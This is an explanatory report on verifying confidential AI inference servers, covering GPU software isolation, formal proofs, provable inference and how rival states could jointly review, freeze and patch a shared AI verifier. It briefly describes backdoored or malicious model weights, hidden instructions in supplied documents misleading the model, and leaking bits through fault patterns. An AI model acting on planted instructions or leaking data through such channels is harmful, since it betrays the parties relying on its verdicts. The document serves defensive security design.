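A developer runs the network once with the full GPU software and records all communication with the card, including register accesses, interrupts and the GPU programs in memory. Later, a small program inside the TEE replays the same commands with new input. This replayer is 30 KB, compared with 48 MB for the normal runtime library of Arm's Mali GPUs. Replay took 25% less time than ordinary, unprotected execution.

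The recording works only on the GPU model it was made on. Even GPUs in the same family differ in their number of cores and the format of their memory tables. Phones contained about 80 GPU models when Park and Lin wrote, too many for most developers to own. Park and Lin therefore ran the GPU software in the cloud and forwarded its commands to the GPU in the user's phone. Forwarding them one at a time was slow. Recording a small network that recognises handwritten digits took about 2,800 register accesses and 117 seconds over a mobile connection. Park and Lin reduced recording to between 10 and 40 seconds by grouping the accesses and predicting their results.

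The relying party must still trust whoever makes the recording, because a malicious driver could insert a harmful command that the replayer would repeat every time. But the driver never handles a real prompt, and a fixed recording is easier to inspect than a driver whose behavior can vary. A validator like Honeycomb's could also check the GPU programs in the recording.

A large language model would be harder to record. Its requests vary in length, and the engine combines them into batches of different sizes, so each combination might need its own recording. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver and the card also agree on new keys at start-up, so encrypted messages from an earlier session would be useless. The replayer would have to include the code for key agreement and encryption. In a later paper, Park and Lin (2023) still worked with mobile GPUs.

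### Keeping the GPU software outside

Most of a GPU driver's work, such as allocating memory and scheduling tasks, does not need access to the user's data. *CAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves the GPU software on the untrusted host. It is designed for Arm's newer kind of TEE, which isolates virtual machines called realms.

The host's GPU software prepares a dummy task with the right memory layout but no real data. A monitor with the highest privilege on the processor checks this preparation and blocks all other software and devices from the GPU's memory. It then replaces the dummy with the real program and data and submits the task. The results go back to the realm. The host can delay or refuse the work but cannot read the data.

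CAGE adds 1,301 lines of code and slows GPU tasks by 2.45% on average. The relying party must trust those lines as well as the rest of Arm's monitor, the software inside the realm and the GPU itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested CAGE's functions on a simulator and measured its speed on a development board with a Mali-T624 GPU, using small image-recognition networks. That GPU shares main memory with the processor, so Arm's existing memory protection can cover both. A data-centre card such as the H100 has its own memory, which this protection does not reach.

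*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances. TrustZone divides such a chip into a secure part, which holds the keys, and a normal part for everything else. If the inference library runs in the secure part, the trusted code there totals 34,865 lines, and a flaw in the library could expose the keys. VECODI instead runs the library in the normal part's memory and blocks other software from that memory while the library runs. This reduces the code in the secure part to 1,523 lines, 4.4% of the original, and adds 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) to each inference.

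The device can also sign a statement that a particular library ran a particular model on the input and produced this result. The signature does not show that the library works correctly. Kiri and colleagues leave that to the model's supplier and acknowledge that a flaw in the library could still lead to a false result. The 1,523 lines are therefore the TCB for the chip's keys. Someone who needs the right answer also has to trust the library, which is most of the code left out of that count.

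Comparisons between these systems are unreliable for the same reason. In their survey of GPU protection, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Wang and Oswald (2024) call it unreasonable to compare the security of two designs by TCB size alone.

### Deleting code that the server never uses

An operator can also remove unused code without changing the software's design. A general-purpose framework such as PyTorch supports training, many kinds of model and several generations of GPU, but an inference server with one fixed model uses only a small part of it. A removal tool runs the intended workload, records which functions the workload calls and deletes the others from the library files.

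Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, cut unused code from four machine-learning frameworks with more than 300 library files between them. Their tool removed up to 75% of the GPU code and up to 72% of the CPU code, and reduced total file size by up to 55%. The software did not slow down, and some workloads ran faster because they had less to load.

These percentages overstate the effect on a source-code review, because deleting nine of ten compiled copies of an operation leaves the source code that produced them. The method is more useful against outside attackers, who cannot exploit a deleted function. NEAR AI's attacker used an administrative function in SGLang that ordinary requests presumably didn't need. Deleting it would have stopped that attack even with the password missing and the proxy flawed.

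Removal tools have two drawbacks for an attested server. A test workload may not call a function that a rare request needs, in which case the tool removes the function and the server fails on that request. The hash of a trimmed cuBLAS file also no longer matches the hash of the file NVIDIA distributes. To show that the trimmed file came from NVIDIA's, the operator has to publish the removal tool and its settings, so that others can trim NVIDIA's file themselves and get the same result.

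A deliberate backdoor would probably survive, since its author would put it in code that every workload uses.

### Results on data-centre GPUs

| Method | Code that remains trusted | Effect on speed | Test hardware and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 82,738 lines and GPU firmware | 11% faster to 27% slower | Consumer AMD card, models up to 124 million parameters |
| Record and replay | 30 KB replayer and the recording | 25% less time | Phone GPUs, small networks |
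| CAGE | 1,301 added lines, Arm's monitor and the realm's software | 2.45% slower | Simulator and development board, small image networks |
| VECODI | 1,523 lines for the keys, and the library for correct results | 0.07% slower | Microcontroller, 76 KB model |
| Deleting unused code | Everything the workload uses | Sometimes faster | Four machine-learning frameworks |

No test of the first four systems used a data-centre GPU or a frontier-size model. GPT-2's 124 million parameters take up about 0.5 GB at four bytes each, roughly a thousandth of Kimi K2's 554 GB. Honeycomb's prototype also ran without SEV-SNP protection for the sandbox, because the researchers had trouble passing the GPU through to it.

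*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) uses NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU with no confidential mode. A trusted program on the CPU sends the GPU a checksum task that keeps the whole card busy, and times the result. If someone has altered the checksum program, the answer is wrong or arrives late. This lets a relying party attest the card without secret keys in its hardware. But the relying party must still trust NVIDIA's driver and runtime library, so the design does little to reduce the amount of trusted software.

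NVIDIA's design puts the driver and the CUDA libraries inside the protected virtual machine, so customers can run existing programs unchanged. Research prototypes divide the software differently, but an operator couldn't adopt one of those designs on an H100 without NVIDIA's help or extensive reverse engineering.

### Checking the answer instead of the software

A cryptographic proof of inference can take the whole inference stack out of the TCB for correctness. The operator commits to a set of weights, then proves for each reply that those weights generated it. The client checks the proof with a program much smaller than the inference stack. To know that the result is correct, the client doesn't need to trust the driver, library or GPU that computed it, because nobody knows a practical way to construct a valid proof of a false result.

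Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype of this kind. Unlike the systems in the table, it runs on current hardware with a large model. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it generates proofs for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at 110 tokens a second on a single H100. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times ordinary inference, far less than that of Ron and Monperrus's compiler proofs, which use related cryptography.

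A 70-fold overhead is too much for a commercial chat service but may be acceptable for a shared AI verifier that gives a few important verdicts a year. If the rate of 110 tokens a second also applies to the input, a verdict on a million tokens of documents would take about two and a half hours to prove on one card.

The proof does not keep anything secret from the machine that produces it, so the parties would still need a TEE to protect their documents. The proving software would run inside the TEE and handle the documents in plaintext, so the method reduces the TCB for correctness but enlarges it for secrecy. The proof also shows only that the agreed weights produced the verdict, which does not protect against a hidden trigger in those weights.

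### What a formal proof covers

In formal verification, someone specifies in a precise logical language what a program should do, then writes a mathematical proof that the program does it for every possible input. A small proof checker confirms each step of the proof. Reviewers have to read the specification and trust the checker, but they don't have to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

The best-known example is the 2009 proof of seL4, the small operating-system kernel from the earlier cost comparison. The proof shows that the kernel's C code does only what the specification permits, which rules out errors such as buffer overflows. It was about 200,000 lines long and assumed that the compiler, hardware, start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors and showed that the kernel keeps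 programs isolated from one another.

seL4's proof does not cover the programs that run on the kernel. An inference engine with a flaw would have the same flaw on seL4, though the kernel could stop an attacker from spreading to other programs. The proof also assumes that devices cannot write to arbitrary memory. GPUs copy data directly to and from main memory, so the system's developers would have to restrict the card with separate hardware and configure that hardware correctly. In practice, NVIDIA's driver and CUDA need Linux. An operator could run Linux as a confined guest on top of seL4, but prompts would still be in plaintext inside that guest.

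Until recently, proofs took so much work to write that the method was practical only for small programs, but AI has made it practical for larger ones. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries in compiled form. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). That is too much for a person to read, so readers rely on the checker to verify the proofs.

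The guarantees apply only to 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB, on a model of Linux and the RISC-V processor design, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They ensure that the program will exit without a crash or memory error, but not that its output will be correct.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of more ambitious properties for the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The proofs apply to the machine code and cover properties such as forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot decrypt earlier messages. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people only have to review the specifications and descriptions of the processor that the proofs rest on, which total about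 26,000 lines.

Attested inference servers use x86 processors from AMD and Intel, whose instruction set is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete run of an x86 Linux program, including the standard C library's start-up code. Even simple x86 functions can be complicated. The function `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, has 316 instructions in the version that runs on the test processor and 14 in a simpler library's RISC-V version. The proof assumes one specific processor, a kernel that grants the program's requests for memory, and no outside interference. The framework used for the proof handles only single-threaded programs with no separately loaded libraries, which excludes vLLM.

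Proofs about machine code don't require the source, so outsiders could in principle prove that NVIDIA's published CUDA user-mode driver never puts an unencrypted prompt in shared memory. They would need a precise description of how the driver communicates with the kernel and the card, most of which NVIDIA has not published. The driver is also far larger than the program Leip describes.

### Proofs about inference

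*Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) presents two proofs about language-model inference itself. ZDR stands for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep customers' prompts. Attestation alone cannot show that a program keeps this promise. In earlier work, Kang and colleagues audited six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. For example, verification could succeed even when the server was running a different model, or without evidence that the CPU and GPU had taken part in the same inference.

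One of the new systems, Verity, is an inference service designed for verification. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. The proofs show that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. They also cover the creation of worker processes and the reuse of private memory.

The other system, Bastion, builds on llama2.c, an existing program of under 1,000 lines that runs Llama 2 models on an ordinary processor. The proof shows that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files and can write output only to one private pipe, a channel to another program. This holds for any weights with the layout of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so even maliciously trained weights could not make the program save a prompt to disk.

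Bastion guarantees where the output goes, but not that it is correct, so a program that wrote nonsense to the pipe would satisfy the guarantee. The program reading from the pipe could store what it receives, unless another proof or review covers that program. Malicious weights could also leak secrets through the wording of an answer.

Neither system comes close to a frontier model. Large models need GPUs, and researchers have started to verify individual GPU programs. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) describes the behaviour of NVIDIA's PTX instructions in Lean, a language and proof checker. An AI model can then write a proof that a GPU program computes the intended function. People have to trust Lean's checker, the description of PTX, the specification and its preconditions, but not the AI. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK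 Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) reports that TensorLean, a similar project, proved 83 of 149 GPU programs correct and exposed 38 bugs.

These proofs only cover the code down to PTX, so they would not detect a backdoor in `ptxas`, which translates PTX into the final machine code. To detect one, someone would have to verify the machine code directly or check each translation from PTX.

| Layer of an inference server | Closest existing proof | What the proof leaves out |
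|---|---|---|
| Operating-system kernel | seL4 | Linux, which the GPU software needs |
| Ordinary libraries | Anthropic and Theorem's work on 123 libraries | x86 processors, and whether the output is right |
| Inference program | Verity and Bastion | Large models, and in Bastion's case correct answers |
| GPU programs | TensorLean and Koska and colleagues | Translation from PTX to machine code |
| CUDA libraries, drivers and GPU firmware | None published | Everything |

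Verification is further along for encryption code than for any layer in the table. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that AI models wrote in x86 assembly language. Every algorithm has a proof that it matches its specification and that its running time does not depend on secret data, so an attacker cannot learn a key by timing it. An operator could use code like this to encrypt connections to clients long before anyone verifies an inference engine.

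### Why a correct proof can give no protection

A proof checker confirms that a program satisfies its specification, but people have to judge whether the specification matches what they intended. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is correct. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

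Mistakes in a security specification can be hard to notice. Kang gives the example of a server that handles Alice's medical record and then a request from Bob, caching intermediate results to avoid repeating work. If the server reads Alice's cache entries while answering Bob, it could reveal part of her record without accessing an invalid address, so a proof of memory safety would still hold. Only a specification that says Bob's answer must not depend on Alice's request would rule out the leak.

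The assumptions can be wrong too. If they contradict each other, any statement about the program can be proved, because no input satisfies them all. This would happen if one assumption required inputs under 10 bytes and another required inputs over 20. Leip's result shows a milder version of the problem. Its statement covers what happens once the program reaches its main function, but allows the program to crash before then. That alone would be true of a program that always leaked data and crashed before reaching its main function, so Leip's version also limits what the program may do during start-up.

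Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to the specification. They work for a verification company, which has an interest in this conclusion, but the examples above support it. Reviewers can test a specification by deliberately adding a flaw to the program. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover that flaw.

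If the parties are rivals, one of them may create a gap deliberately. A party that wanted access to the other's documents could define "authorised client" to include one extra key, and the checker would accept a proof about a server with a backdoor. But the gap would have to be in the specification or its assumptions, which are much shorter than the software. At the review rates used earlier, one person could read the 26,000 lines in the trusted part of the Signal proof in 52 to 289 hours, while reading a whole inference server could take decades.

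## How two rival parties could review, freeze and update the same software

A shared AI verifier reads confidential material from two parties who distrust each other and reports an agreed finding to both. For example, two governments might let it read records from each other's data centres and report only whether each side has kept to a limit on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running such checks in TEEs that accept only code both sides have approved. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a cooperative trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed how organisations can inspect each other's code and then run it on private data. Rivals would need a procedure that protects each side even if the other is dishonest.

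### A joint procedure and its possible abuses

The two parties first agree on a snapshot, which contains the exact source code of every open component, the compilers, the build instructions, the closed NVIDIA files and the model weights. Each keeps a complete copy. A dishonest party could argue for a version that it already knows has a flaw. The other could guard against this by picking at random among several recent releases, or by insisting on releases from before the negotiations began, when nobody had a reason to plant flaws in them to target this machine. Older releases have more publicly known flaws, which the parties would have to fix before starting.

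Each party then reviews the snapshot with its own staff and AI models. Neither tells the other which files it examines most closely, because a saboteur who knew would hide a backdoor elsewhere. Afterwards they exchange lists of the problems they found. This exchange is the weakest step, because neither party can tell whether the other's list is complete.

Next, each party compiles the image on machines that the other has never handled. Different compilers would produce different binaries, so both parties must use the same one for the final build. To produce it, each party independently obtains a starting compiler, uses it to compile the agreed compiler's source, and then compiles that source again with the resulting compiler, as in Wheeler's test. If both end up with the same compiler binary, a hidden backdoor could survive only if both starting compilers contained it. A dishonest party has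 little to gain at this step. But both parties have to use the same closed copy of `ptxas`, so matching builds are no evidence that it is free of backdoors.

To compare results, each party first sends a commitment, which is a hash of its measurement together with a long random number. Each reveals its measurement and number only after both commitments have arrived, so neither can copy the other's answer. A dishonest party could still report a false mismatch to stall the talks, so the rules should require both to hand over their binaries and build settings whenever the results differ. The honest party can then repeat the other's build and find the cause. Its safety doesn't depend on the other's answer, because it will check the running machine against the value it calculated itself.

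Both parties then sign a document that fixes the reference values. It has to include a value for every register, the firmware and driver versions of each GPU, and an expiry date. A dishonest party might ask to leave out a register because it "varies between machines", or to accept a certain version "or later". Either exception could let it change the software without the other's consent. The parties may also distrust a chip designer's published values. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, suggests that the two sides could create firmware reference values jointly by emulating a correct start-up inside a confidential computing environment.

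At every run, each party sends a fresh nonce, checks the CPU and GPU reports against the signed values, and only then releases the key to its encrypted documents. The party that hosts the machine can still switch it off if it expects an unwelcome verdict. Either party could try to learn more than it should by asking many slightly different questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the agreement should fix both the questions and the number of runs. Either party could also attack the running machine through a flaw it left off its list.

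### When two programs must each contain the other's measurement

The parties may want their machines to check each other without human help. Suppose B keeps its documents on a gateway that releases them only to the agreed AI server. The server accepts documents only from the agreed gateway, because a false one could supply forged records. Each program then needs the other's measurement. Writing the server's measurement into the gateway changes the gateway's measurement. Writing that new value into the server changes the server's measurement, so the gateway has to be updated again, and so on.

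In a toy example of the problem, each program is a four-digit number, with two digits for its own code followed by two for the other program's measurement. A program's measurement is again its remainder after division by 97. The gateway's code is 12 and the server's is 45, and the gateway initially has 00 in place of the server's measurement.

| Round | Gateway program | Gateway's measurement | Server program | Server's measurement |
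|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 36 | 4536 | 74 |
| 2 | 1274 | 13 | 4513 | 51 |
| 3 | 1251 | 87 | 4587 | 28 |

In every round, the gateway contains a value that the server no longer has. More rounds don't help, because no pair of values works for both programs here. With SHA-384, a matching pair might exist, but nobody knows a practical way to find one.

*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) describes programs that each calculate the other's measurement instead of storing it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that if a computable task uses a program's own source code, some program can do the task without being given that source. A later version of the theorem covers groups of programs that use each other's source. Quines, which are programs that print their own source code, use the same trick.

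In the toy version, both programs contain a shared block, 1245, which holds both pieces of code. Each complete program is a two-digit label followed by that block, so the gateway is 011245 and the server is 021245. The gateway's code now includes an instruction to write the label 02, copy the shared block after it and hash the result. It gets a remainder of 2, which is the server's measurement. The server does the same with the label 01 and gets 90, the gateway's measurement. Neither program contains either measurement, so calculating them doesn't change the programs.

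With real programs, a tool puts the source of both into the shared block before deployment. When the gateway runs, it reconstructs the server's source byte for byte, rebuilds the server's image, calculates the measurement and compares it with the one in the server's attestation report. If the build weren't reproducible, the gateway would calculate a wrong value and reject an honest server.

Imamura tested this with two very small programs in AWS Nitro Enclaves. Each took just under seven seconds to rebuild the other and calculate its measurement, compared with less than a tenth of a second to hash the source alone. Rebuilding an inference server would take far longer, and the gateway would have to hold all of the server's compilers and libraries. Imamura suggests using a certificate from an attested build instead, which may mean trusting another hardware maker. The method is still at an early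 stage. The enclaves calculated each other's measurements but did not attest to each other. In a second demonstration, Python scripts did attest to each other, but they used software imitations of the security chips.

Several older methods also avoid the circle. A group of approved signers can publish the measurements, but the two rivals would first have to agree on the signers. MAGE, a design for Intel SGX, stores partly computed hashes instead of source code. This lets a participant keep its program secret, but each type of TEE needs its own version of the tools. On SEV-SNP and TDX, the host can write the other program's measurement at launch into a field that appears in the attestation report but does not affect the launch measurement.

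The launch field is probably enough for two governments. Both know the two reference values and can read the field in each report, so they would notice if the host had entered a wrong value. Imamura's method suits machines that have to check each other unattended. It also helps reviewers, because the source of either program contains the source of both.

By default, changing one line gives every program in the group a new measurement. Imamura describes a way to keep the measurements of programs that don't depend on the changed one, but this can't work for two programs that check each other. A fix to the AI server would therefore also require both parties to approve a new gateway.

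### Freezing the software while flaws keep appearing

Freezing the software lets reviewers keep studying the same code. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, advises assuming that a system has vulnerabilities unless it has had extreme scrutiny for years or decades. Software that changes every week never gets that scrutiny. But reviewers will find flaws in the frozen code, and each fix changes the measurement, so both parties have to accept the new one. The table uses invented but plausible dates to show how long this might take.

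| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Developers disclose a flaw in the inference engine and publish a fix |
| 1 | Attackers have a working exploit |
| 2 | The parties agree on which changes to adopt |
| 6 | A finishes its review |
| 11 | B finishes its review |
| 13 | Both have built the new image, and their measurements match |
| 21 | Both governments have signed the new reference value |

The machine is vulnerable to a known exploit for 20 days, eight of which go on signatures. If n such flaws appear at random times during a year and each takes d days to fix, the share of the year with at least one open flaw is about

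1 − e^(−nd/365)

With 12 flaws a year and a 21-day process for each, the share is 50%. If the parties cut the process to three days, the share falls to 9%.

A verifier that gives four verdicts a year can wait for a fix, whereas a commercial service cannot shut down for half the year. The two parties could agree that either may halt the machine while a known flaw remains unfixed, and that new software needs approval from both. Delaying a fix would then keep the machine switched off instead of leaving it vulnerable. However, a party that feared the next verdict could keep the machine off by reporting one trivial flaw after another. To prevent this, neutral experts with a deadline could decide which flaws are serious enough to justify a halt.

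Reviewing only the changed lines and the code that depends on them saves most of the work. Suppose a fix changes 40 lines. At the 90 to 500 lines an hour used earlier for the whole server, reading them takes 5 to 27 minutes. If another 2,000 lines depend on them, the full review takes 4 to 23 hours, compared with 18,000 to 100,000 hours for everything the server could run.

Developers often publish a fix only as part of a new release. If that release also changes 60,000 other lines, reviewing it takes 120 to 670 hours. The parties can avoid this by copying only the fix's 40 lines into their frozen version (backporting). After a few years of backporting, they would have a version that nobody else runs or tests.

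Reproducible builds make it easier to confirm that an update is as small as it looks. Files that a fix doesn't affect should be identical to the old ones. If the image has 5,000 files and the fix changes one library, the reviewers can check that only this library and the programs that include its code have new hashes. They should ask for an explanation of any other difference.

A dishonest party could still spread a backdoor over several updates. An update in January might add a setting that disables a length check, and one in June might add a tool that changes the setting. Reviewers who saw only the new lines could reasonably approve both, so the parties also need to review the whole system from time to time. An update cannot fix every flaw. As Baker and colleagues point out, manufacturers often store a chip's first start-up code in memory that no update can change, so a serious flaw there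 might force the parties to replace the hardware.

### Why a party may keep a flaw to itself

A party that reports a flaw protects its own documents but gives up a way to read the other's or falsify a verdict. It does better by keeping the flaw secret if

v > q × w + c × k

where v is the value of exploiting the flaw, q is the chance that the other party has also found it, w is the damage if the other party used it, c is the chance of getting caught, and k is the cost of getting caught. The last term comes from a cryptographic model of cheats who want to stay hidden, which Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies to rival states. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, and published the paper as a working draft in 2026.

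Suppose v and w are both 10, q is 30%, c is 10% and k is 50. The right-hand side is 3 + 5 = 8, so the party keeps the flaw. If q rises to 60%, the right-hand side becomes 11, and the party does better by reporting it.

Governments have kept software flaws secret so they could exploit them. The US National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Windows for years and reportedly told Microsoft only after learning that its attack tool was no longer secret. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Almost two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to spread to computers around the world that had not installed the fix.

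Harack and colleagues recommend developing the software openly and paying large bounties to anyone who finds a flaw. Only the first person to report a flaw would be paid, which gives finders a reason to hurry. A bounty can't match what a flaw may be worth to an intelligence agency, but each additional outside searcher raises q. Whistleblower programmes could raise c, since an engineer might reveal that a government was withholding a flaw. These measures work less well if one party has a much stronger private AI model than everyone else, because its model could find flaws that outsiders miss.

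Freezing also gives an attacker time to practise. Cankaya notes that a state can rehearse attacks in secret on a replica of the system and use only those that prove reliable. If the image is reproducible, the attacker can practise on an exact copy of the software.

### Stronger AI attackers and isolation from networks

Cankaya assumes that the attackers are states that use AI to help them hack. As AI models improve, unchanged code becomes easier to attack. In 2026, AI found serious flaws in PHP, although PHP's source code had been public since the 1990s.

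An AI review mainly finds flaws that current models can detect. If two parties search their software with the best models available in April and then freeze it, an attacker in December can search the same code with better ones. The parties should therefore repeat the review whenever much stronger models appear. The AI search takes little effort, but each serious flaw it finds requires another round of joint approval.

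An air gap (no connection to outside networks) makes old code much less risky. NEAR AI's attacker, for example, could not have reached an isolated server. The parties could also remove the web server and most of the network code. If only two of the 12 flaws a year were in code that an attacker could still reach, the share of the year with an open flaw would fall from 50% to 11%, even if each fix took 21 days.

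The two parties are the most important attackers here, and they can still attack across the air gap through the documents each supplies for the verifier to read. A malformed file could exploit a bug in the program that opens it, and a hidden instruction in the text could mislead the model. Using plain text in one fixed format would greatly reduce the danger from malformed files, but not from hidden instructions.

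Information can also escape without a network. Harack and colleagues warn that stopping all electromagnetic and acoustic signals is much harder than removing cables. They cite work showing that detailed measurements of a GPU's power use can reveal data even in confidential mode. Guards and technicians could also carry information out.

Isolation also complicates attestation. The machine cannot contact NVIDIA's online service to check whether a certificate is still valid, so someone has to bring in recent data on certificate status, and the parties must agree on how old that data may be. The attestation report still has to leave the room, so the parties should collect it before any documents enter, when the machine has no secrets that a malicious program could hide in the report.

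Isolation is therefore a good reason to accept slower updates, but not to stop updating. The most urgent fixes would be to the code that opens documents, runs the model and releases the verdict.

### One shared system or several separate ones

The procedure so far assumes that two rivals can come to trust the same software. Harack and colleagues think this is possible with existing technology, although it would take significant effort to build or rebuild the hardware and software so that both parties can check them. Engineers from both sides could develop the system together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or the parties could open it to public scrutiny. It would run in a neutral data centre that both parties inspect and monitor. The test questions would stay secret so that nobody can prepare for them.

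The same researchers consider the hardware a serious obstacle because nobody knows how to inspect a leading-edge chip completely without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. Harack, the report's lead author, wrote in 2026 that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but nobody should assume it can protect state secrets. Scher and Thiergart had already called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

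Cankaya starts from the stricter rule that a party should distrust foreign chips and any software that is neither formally verifiable nor made in its own country, even after inspecting them. Under this rule, a party would still distrust Linux and vLLM after reproducing their builds, because a match shows which source code the binary came from, not whether that code is safe.

Cankaya therefore proposes at least three separate computers in an isolated room. Each party supplies one that it trusts, and a third party supplies another. The computers should have different supply chains and as little software in common as possible. Optical splitters, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, give every computer the same input. The computers' outputs must agree before anything leaves the room. A further device then removes signals hidden in the light or its timing, and both parties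 receive the same result.

Few countries could make a fast AI chip that meets the rule, so each party would pair a small trusted computer with a fast untrusted one. To check a claimed result, the small computer sends the fast one the inputs but not the claim, so the fast one can't fake a match without doing the computation. A verifier that reaches a new verdict has no earlier claim to compare it with, so it has to rely on agreement between the three systems.

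Separate systems would remove much of the conflict between freezing and patching, because each party could update its own computer without the other's approval. The outputs would still have to match, but different hardware adds numbers in different orders, which can change the results slightly. Cankaya addresses this by recording the hardware, software versions and batch sizes, then emulating the original order of additions. This works for a 4-billion-parameter model but is slow. Limiting the output to a few fixed verdicts would also help, although a tiny difference could still change the verdict in a close case.

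The design makes a false verdict hard to produce, because a dishonest party controls only its own computer and has to compromise the other two. If it has a 20% chance of compromising one and a 5% chance of compromising the other, and the two have no weakness in common, it succeeds 1% of the time. Harack and colleagues use the same figures to explain the value of independent checks. But a single malfunctioning or dishonest computer can block every result.

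Secrecy is harder to protect, because every party's computer handles the other side's documents in plaintext. Only the room and the output controls prevent a leak, and Cankaya acknowledges that even a few bits could matter. A malicious computer could send a bit by causing a fault at a chosen moment, so Cankaya proposes a limit on faults. The limit has to account for the number of runs, because with 100 runs and at most three faults, a computer could produce any of 166,751 patterns of success and failure, enough to send 17 bits.

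Cankaya's paper is more convincing in its case against a state that finds a flaw and conceals it, since everyone who relies on a shared system is exposed to the same flaw. It is less convincing on secrecy, because a leak from one of the three computers is enough to break it. Nobody has built the complete system, and Cankaya published the draft partly to find out what is wrong with it.

Baker and colleagues would not rely on either approach alone. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the AI chips, taps on network connections, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that current chip security can be broken, and they cite 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related features.

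For the technical layers, they set out four tasks at each level, from hardware to application: disclose the design, confirm that the real component matches it, test the component for vulnerabilities, and fix or work around any that are found. Reproducible builds help with the second task, but the GPU firmware doesn't meet the first because its design is closed.

They are more hopeful about the lower layers of software. A purpose-built operating system could be much smaller than Linux, and some open-source hypervisors have attack surfaces of only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert they interviewed thought that such a hypervisor, for example KVM, could suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. But KVM is part of the Linux kernel, so a party that chose it would still depend on code outside that small core. A small hypervisor also would not shrink the GPU driver or the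 inference engine.

### What nuclear inspectors did with simple machines

Nuclear arms control has faced a similar problem. An inspector wants to know whether an object is a real warhead, but its radiation spectrum would reveal design secrets. Engineers therefore built devices that take the measurement and show only a yes or no. Cankaya describes two. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and TRIS uses custom hardware for a single comparison.

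*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) describes a prototype that Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built around the 6502, a 1975 processor best known for its use in early home computers. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to examine under a microscope. Its designers did not know that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to add a backdoor for that purpose.

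An NVIDIA H100 has about 80 billion transistors, roughly 23 million times as many, and no processor from the 1970s could run a large language model. According to Cankaya, even in the nuclear field, three decades of work have produced mutually trusted electronics only for very simple functions. One review found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

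The precedent is more useful for the equipment around the AI. A simple device could compare three verdicts, count the runs and let only "compliant", "not compliant" or "unsure" leave the room. The TrustGuard research project has shown that a small device can also do more demanding checks. Its prototype examines a much larger processor's work before releasing any output, and its design is 3,543 lines of hardware-description code. One person could read that in about 39 hours at the slower review rate.

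The most promising arrangement for two states probably combines these ideas. They would run the agreed, attested software in an isolated room, update it under joint rules, and put simple, separately built devices where data leaves the room. An attacker who found a flaw in the inference engine could still falsify the verdict, but would have very little capacity to send out the documents.
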